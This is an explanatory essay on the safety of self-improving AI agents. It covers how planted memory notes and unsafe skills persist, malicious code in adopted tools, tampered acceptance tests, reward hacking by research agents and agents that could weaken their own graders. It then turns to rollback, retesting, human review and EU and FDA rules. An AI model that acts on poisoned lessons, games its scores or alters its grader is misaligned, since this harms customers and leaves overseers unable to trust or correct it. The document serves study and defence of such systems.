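An attacker who misleads an agent within one conversation normally loses that influence when the conversation ends. If the agent saves what it was told, the influence can last as long as the memory does. Let p be the chance that the agent retrieves a planted note and acts on it during any one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n tasks is

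1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A harmful note that seldom affects what an agent does is still dangerous if nobody removes it. If the note has a 2% chance of affecting each task, independently of the others, the chance that it affects at least one task in 100 is 87%.

Saving a claim can also make it look more trustworthy. If a customer writes that the shop now accepts returns for 90 days, the agent can see that the claim comes from a customer. Once the agent has saved the note "returns: 90 days", the record of who said it may be lost. If the agent later builds that limit into a skill, the claim becomes a step that it simply carries out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 683 papers, therefore separates permission to store something from permission to let it guide an action. An agent might reasonably be allowed to store the customer's message but not to treat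 it as the shop's returns policy.

Removing a planted lesson is harder than planting it. An attacker needs only one route from the lesson to a harmful action. As with outdated facts, the defender has to find both the lesson and everything the agent derived from it, including notes and skills. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these notes and skills, or on whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

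The experiment by Mao and colleagues also measures this risk, because the attacker supplied the harmful tasks. The attacker could not edit the skill library and did not know the later tasks. In a follow-up with two of the 21 combinations, three harmful tasks raised the rate of harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The starting rate is strangely high compared with the 1.5% in the harmless version of the main experiment, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates made little difference, because the methods kept the unsafe step and added useful ones around it.

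The order of the tasks affected how much harm the agents did during the learning phase. When all the harmful tasks came first, the agents caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 19.8% when the harmful tasks came last. An unsafe skill that enters the library early has more chances to do damage before anyone finds it. The rate in the new session was similar either way.

Agents can also take in harmful material by adopting tools from the internet. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the cases and the worst 0.3%. When told to assess each project's safety first, the best model and another that had refused 2.7% each refused about 69%. The test doesn't measure whether agents still accept safe projects, so an agent that rejected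 everything would score 100%.

Attackers can also exploit the tools an agent writes for itself. In 25 other cases, Shao and colleagues had agents solve an ordinary task, save any tool they wrote, and then handle a similar task with potentially dangerous input. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the saved tool, and the rest came from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. A model that wrote new code for each task might make the same mistakes, but a saved tool repeats them every time the agent uses it.

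An acceptance test gives no protection if an outsider has tampered with it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines this risk for self-modifying coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. A corrupted benchmark could favor changes that make the agent write less secure code in later work.

### When improvement doesn't bring more harm

Self-improvement doesn't always make an agent less safe. In six of the 21 combinations that Mao and colleagues tested, agents caused no harm in the new session. Four of the six used SkillOpt, which produced no such harm on any agent. On OpenClaw, SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved. On Codex, the agent retrieved unsafe skills in 12% of tasks but caused no harm with them. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the agent's score improves, but completing a harmful task raised the score in this experiment, so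 the acceptance test did not screen out unsafe edits. SkillOpt's results may depend on retrieval and on the particular tasks, so they might not hold elsewhere.

In four combinations, three of them on Codex, agents also carried out fewer harmful tasks during the learning phase than agents that learned nothing. With SkillOpt on Codex, the share of harmful tasks carried out fell from 65.3% to 56.4%.

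Mao and colleagues found a low rate of harm, 1.5%, when they gave agents harmless requests after purely harmless practice. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents harmful requests and found that harmless practice made every model less safe. Together, the results suggest that an agent with only harmless experience rarely causes harm unprompted but becomes easier to misuse.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that reward hacking became less common as an agent rewrote its own code. They studied AIDE², the research system whose original and revised improvers had performed about equally well, on a kind of task that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Each agent tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips and saw only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the programs in training three neural networks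 to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked the measure in 55% of 38 cases, an intermediate version in 39%, and the final version in 32%. An agent that people had developed over two years did so in 39%.

The way AIDE² chose its rewrites may have helped reduce hacking. Each agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the system kept or rejected the agent based on its results on hidden data, so exploiting the visible score brought no lasting advantage. This fits the Darwin Gödel Machine results, where visible checks led to more gaming. However, Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites had reduced the hacking. The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to nine cases in one line of agents, which shows that an agent can hack less as it improves but doesn't establish that this is usual.

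During the same run, the agent found and repaired a grader that crashed on every test case if a single one failed. An agent that can repair its grader could also weaken it, so a person should review any edit to the grader, even one that looks helpful.

Stronger models do not consistently resist misevolution. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the fewest harmful web requests both before and after learning. On the household tasks, it carried out more harmful requests than any other model, and the small Qwen3-8B carried out the fewest, perhaps because it failed more often at tasks in general. Among the models that Shao and colleagues gave misleading histories, GPT-5 took the harmful shortcut least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, though both were among the strongest models at the time. Safety training probably helps in some roles, since the three models that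 Biddulph and Carroll used as optimizers were reluctant to propose exploits, although they still wrote them when told to.

Most of the models in these safety tests date from 2025, and the largest study of unsafe skills used only MiniMax-M2.7. A newer model might recognize more unsafe skills before following them, but it might also follow its saved procedures more faithfully, including the harmful steps.

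## How can an agent's changes to itself be checked and undone?

Developers test a model for safety before release, but an agent built on it keeps changing afterward. A month into its job, the refund agent may have a rewritten prompt, a dozen skills and several hundred notes. In the notation of the update rule, the developer tested π(θ, c(0)), and customers now deal with π(θ, c(t)). Although the weights θ are the same, the old test results may no longer hold, since agents that practiced only on harmless tasks later carried out harmful requests more often.

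### What needs testing again

The new tests have to run with the agent's saved state loaded, because an agent with an empty memory wouldn't show the effects of what it has learned. They should include both harmful and ordinary requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends automated tests of ability and safety before a new skill enters the library, and a review of recent skills whenever performance drops on any category of task.

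Running every test after every edit would usually cost too much. A change to the prompt or the control code can affect all of an agent's work, so it justifies running them all. An edit to a single note might get only a short set of tests, with the full set run at regular intervals and whenever the model or the agent's permissions change. Tallam (*Layered Mutability*, 2026) argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing, even if another part is easier to read. For example, a monthly review of the prompt reveals little about a memory that changes every hour.

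Each test should also compare the agent with the version that people originally approved. Suppose the shop accepts any edit that lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After 20 edits, the rate could be 20 points lower even though every edit followed the rule. Tallam calls this "compositional drift" and considers it a more likely failure than a sudden decline.

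### Rolling back an edit

A version history stores each state of the harness, so people can see what changed and restore an earlier version. It can't detect a bad edit, but it limits how long the damage lasts once somebody notices. In the OpenAI cookbook example by Kwatra and colleagues, however, the function that restores an old prompt also deletes every later version, along with the evidence of what went wrong. *EvoAgent* (2026) keeps only one previous version of each skill, so after two bad edits in a row, the last good version could not be restored.

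Agent platforms offer only partial rollback for memory. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), Google's Vertex platform keeps a revision history for each memory, and a developer can restore an old revision by its identifier. Google's Agent Development Kit and OpenAI's Agents SDK can undo items within a session. None of these can restore the whole long-term memory to its state on a given date. The shop would want to do that if it discovered that an attacker had been feeding its agent false claims since Tuesday.

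Restoring one part of an agent may not restore its behavior. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original self-description told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive. The agent then collected memories from users who wanted speed and confidence. Finally, Tallam restored the original description and left the memory alone. A second model scored the answers to five difficult requests, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style:

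| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The experiment used only five tasks and one model, so it can't establish how large the effect usually is. It also had no control agent that met the same users under the original description. Such an agent might have saved the same preferences and become just as decisive, in which case the memories alone would explain the result. Either way, someone who restored the description and checked nothing else would have wrongly believed the agent was back to normal.

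The safest response is to restore everything to one date, but that throws away good lessons too. A record of where each note came from allows a more selective repair. The harness used in most of the Continual-ARC tests, described in *Prime Agent* (2026), records what triggered each edit and what effect it was supposed to have. If the software also logs which notes were in context when the agent wrote a new one, people can trace everything that a false note might have influenced. The list will be too long, since the agent ignores much of what it loads, but it is a starting point. A record of origin can't show whether a note is true, because even an honest customer can be wrong about the returns policy.

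Undoing a single edit can also be difficult. If an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new harness contains only the 60, so the software must have saved the old value beforehand, as well as whether the setting existed at all. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write harness edits, each with its own undo procedure, for 600 simulated tasks. They applied and undid each edit in a range of starting states and compared the harness before and after. The edits improved the harness in 478 cases, but in 197 of those (41%) the undo procedure failed the test.

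To pass, a procedure had to work in at least 19 of 20 hidden states in each of two sets. When first asked to repair its 197 failed procedures, the model fixed none. Of these, 143 needed commands that the model didn't have, such as one for putting processing steps back in their original order. Once the model had those commands, it repaired 142 of the 143. So the main obstacle was often that the software lacked the necessary undo commands. However, these tests undid each edit immediately, and a working agent would usually discover a problem only after many further edits had built on the first.

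*Exo* (2026), a design for agents that edit their own code while running, can separately roll back the code, the agent's saved state and its working environment. It keeps the original record of events even after a rollback. *Exo* acknowledges limits on reversing effects outside the system, and restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment. For such actions, a delay or a spending cap is more useful than a version history. For instance, the shop could hold refunds above $200 until the next morning.

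### Parts the agent can't edit

Most designs prevent the agent from changing some parts of the system. *Prime Agent* lets the agent add notes to its prompt but never rewrite the base prompt. *EvoAgent* lets the agent change a user's profile and its own memory and skills, but not the tools, the code that assembles its context, or the procedure that produces improvements. The agent can't change a skill directly. It has to propose the change, and the software rejects the proposal if the skill has changed since the agent wrote the proposal.

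In *Exo*, the agent can rewrite the program that runs it, but a separate program called the guardian must build and activate the new version. The default guardian checks only that the new code builds. It would have accepted the submission check that stopped a coding agent from fixing any bugs, because that code ran without errors. *Exo* suggests that a guardian could watch how a new version behaves for a while before making the switch permanent.

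Protecting a sentence in the prompt keeps it there, but many later notes can still steer the model away from it. Limits in code are firmer, like the function that won't pay a late refund regardless of the model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is too optimistic in arguing that an agent whose skills can use only approved tools can't exceed its original scope, because approved tools can do harm in combination. For example, an agent allowed to look up orders and send emails could leak a customer's address.

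The grader needs protection most, since an agent that can alter its own score can get any edit accepted. The agent's reports about its edits also need independent checks. In *EvoUndo*, the model lists the parts of the harness that an edit affects, and the software checks independently by comparing the harness before and after the edit. When Sah and colleagues deliberately left effects out of 300 lists, the comparison flagged all 300, and it flagged none of 300 complete lists.

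Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach prevents tampering, but the agent can still exploit a badly designed grader. In the OpenAI example, two of the four graders reward exact chemical names and similarity to the source, and the rewriting model's instructions call for every explicit detail. After five rewrites, the summarizer's prompt included the rule "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret". The acceptance rule was also loose. On the first document section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 across the four graders and failed, while its second replacement averaged 0.762 and passed because three of the four graders passed it.

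### One hundred useless edits

Acceptance tests like GRASP's clearly help, but every test on a limited number of tasks lets some edits through by luck. Suppose an agent proposes 100 edits that look harmless and do nothing useful, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The expected number of false acceptances is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If the agent also proposes 10 useful edits and the test passes 80% of them, the harness gains 8 useful edits and 5 useless ones. The useless ones make up 38% of the accepted edits. They take up context, and some may do harm that the test doesn't measure.

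The shop could demand stronger evidence or retest the successful edits on new tasks. The table compares these options, assuming chance variation in the scores is normally distributed.

| Procedure | Useless edits accepted, of 100 | Useful edits accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One test with a 5% false-pass rate | 5 | 8 |
| One test with a 0.05% false-pass rate | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| A 5% test, then another on fresh tasks | 0.25 | 6.4 |

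The stricter threshold removes nearly all the useless edits but also most of the useful ones. Getting back to 8 useful edits would take about 2.8 times as many test tasks per proposal. The second test adds far fewer tasks in total, because only about 13 of the 110 edits reach it.

The tasks must be fresh because an edit that passed by luck suited the earlier tasks and will probably pass them again. Reusing tasks also invites overfitting. A model that reads the failed runs can write rules that fit only those 20 old refund requests, and even pass-or-fail results alone gradually reveal which wordings tend to pass. The shop could set aside newly settled requests each week for acceptance tests, then keep them afterward to check that the agent hasn't lost old abilities.

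In the OpenAI example, the code for GEPA takes its validation tasks from the first tenth of the training set without removing them. GEPA can therefore read the tasks meant to show whether it has overfitted. Kwatra and colleagues do advise periodic retests on data the optimizer hasn't seen.

Published research faces the same problem of repeated testing. Biddulph and Carroll tested three changes to their optimization procedure in each of three settings, for nine tests in all. One result had a p-value of 0.047, meaning that a change with no effect would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value to 0.33.

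Fixed checks in code can reduce the noise. *SKILL.nb* (2026) warns that one wrong saved lesson can silently corrupt an agent's later behavior. It replaces a model's judgment of each new workflow with checks that give the same answer every time. The agent's own runs still vary, and a fixed check finds only the faults its author thought of.

### Human review and gradual release

Some companies review an agent's edits the way programmers review code. Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts* describes an agent that posts recommendations in the team's chat. Once a day it compares them with what the team did, updates its skill files and opens a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before accepting it. Warp thinks an agent should rewrite its own instructions, "but not silently." In Warp's *Build a self-improving agent*, a scheduled agent studies how people correct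 another agent that sorts incoming issues, and proposes changes to that agent's skills in the same way.

Kwatra and colleagues recommend human approval for new prompts in production, although their sample code adopts them automatically. A reviewer would have noticed that a summarizer had been told not to summarize, but reviewers are worse at predicting how a reasonable instruction will change an agent's behavior. They also never see much of what an agent saves. In *EvoAgent*, changes to skills go through a proposal, but the agent writes directly to its long-term memory. Tallam's agent stayed decisive after the rollback because of what was in its memory.

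Gradual release can catch problems that reviewers and tests miss. The shop could send 5% of its requests to the new version and compare the outcomes with those of the old one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels regulation think tank, describes such comparisons as common practice for new models. If the new version handles 300 requests without a serious failure, the shop can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 10,000 requests a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 serious failures. The estimate also depends on the shop recognizing failures and on the agent staying the same during the trial, so its memory has to be frozen throughout.

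### Are readable edits safer than new weights?

The strongest argument for keeping an agent's learning in text is that people can read it, change one line and leave the rest alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises against letting production agents change their own weights at all. Tallam offers a rough formula for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

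Each factor runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, an editable self-description has a load of 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The ranking depends heavily on these guesses. Tallam sets the reversibility of weights at 0.1, but a developer who keeps new lessons in a removable adapter can restore the old weights exactly by deleting one file. Raising the reversibility to 0.9 lowers the load for weights to 0.10, well below memory's. Removing one bad lesson from an adapter while keeping the others would still be hard, and is easier when the lessons are stored as text.

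Biddulph and Carroll provide the most direct evidence on whether optimized text reveals bad behavior. They found that cheating was easier to detect in GEPA's prompts than in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. The models used to judge this agreed with human readers on 88% of labels.

Biddulph and Carroll also made the prompts easier to review by removing instructions that didn't affect the score. In all three settings, prompts less than half as long kept at least 95% of the score and revealed the cheating just as often. A person could trim an agent's edits the same way before reviewing them.

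But a prompt only needs to describe behavior that the model wouldn't show without it. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticized its own answers whatever its prompt, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction against criticism. If the refund agent's model already gives in to angry customers, a rating system can reward that habit for months without any note describing it. Some prompts also work indirectly. One included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would find such lines odd and remove them, which seems plausible for one short prompt.

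A working agent produces far more text than that. If 50 agents each save 20 notes a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each note, the reviews take 33 hours a day. Reading notes one at a time can also miss harm caused by a combination of notes. One of the shop's notes might allow exceptions to the 30-day limit for loyal customers, and another might suggest treating anyone who mentions an earlier order as loyal. Each sounds reasonable, but together they let anyone get a late refund by mentioning an earlier order. A set of 100 notes contains 4,950 pairs, and SafeEvolve's inspection of each new skill isn't designed to check them.

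The argument also holds only if the text explains the agent's behavior. Agents often perform about as well with garbled lessons as with real ones, so a reviewer may approve a sensible rule that the agent then ignores. The evidence supports reading an agent's edits as a quick check for obvious faults, but changes to text still need behavioral tests, as changes to weights do.

### What the law covers

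The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, this means a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

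The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the lawmakers' explanation, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording doesn't mention weights, so it could include an agent that edits its prompt or memory.

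It's less clear whether a provider can determine such edits in advance, since nobody knows what a hiring agent will write in its notes months from now. The provider could specify which files the agent may change, which tests each edit must pass and how far the agent's accuracy may move, but the Act doesn't settle whether such limits are enough. CERRE lists "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" and agent scaffolding among the changes that could affect compliance, but doesn't discuss an agent's saved notes as a separate category. If an agent noted that applicants with career gaps tend to leave jobs early, the note could change who gets an interview even though the model and code stayed the same.

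CERRE also describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into other systems. A planned update to the first system could make the others less reliable, even though nobody had modified them. General-purpose agents often have no initial assessment to compare changes with. In June 2026, CERRE was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. The law firm Hogan Lovells also considers the rules unclear for medical devices that keep learning after sale.

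These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the start date for systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives August 2, 2028. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's site still shows the earlier wording.

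In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance, the agency allows for automatic updates but asks for specific changes that the maker can test. This approach suits a model retrained on new scans better than an agent that writes open-ended notes.

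Neither the EU exception nor the FDA's plans clearly cover edits to prompts and memory, though a provider could try to get them covered by describing the permitted edits and their tests beforehand. A refund agent would normally fall outside both sets of rules, so the shop must decide how much testing the agent's edits need.
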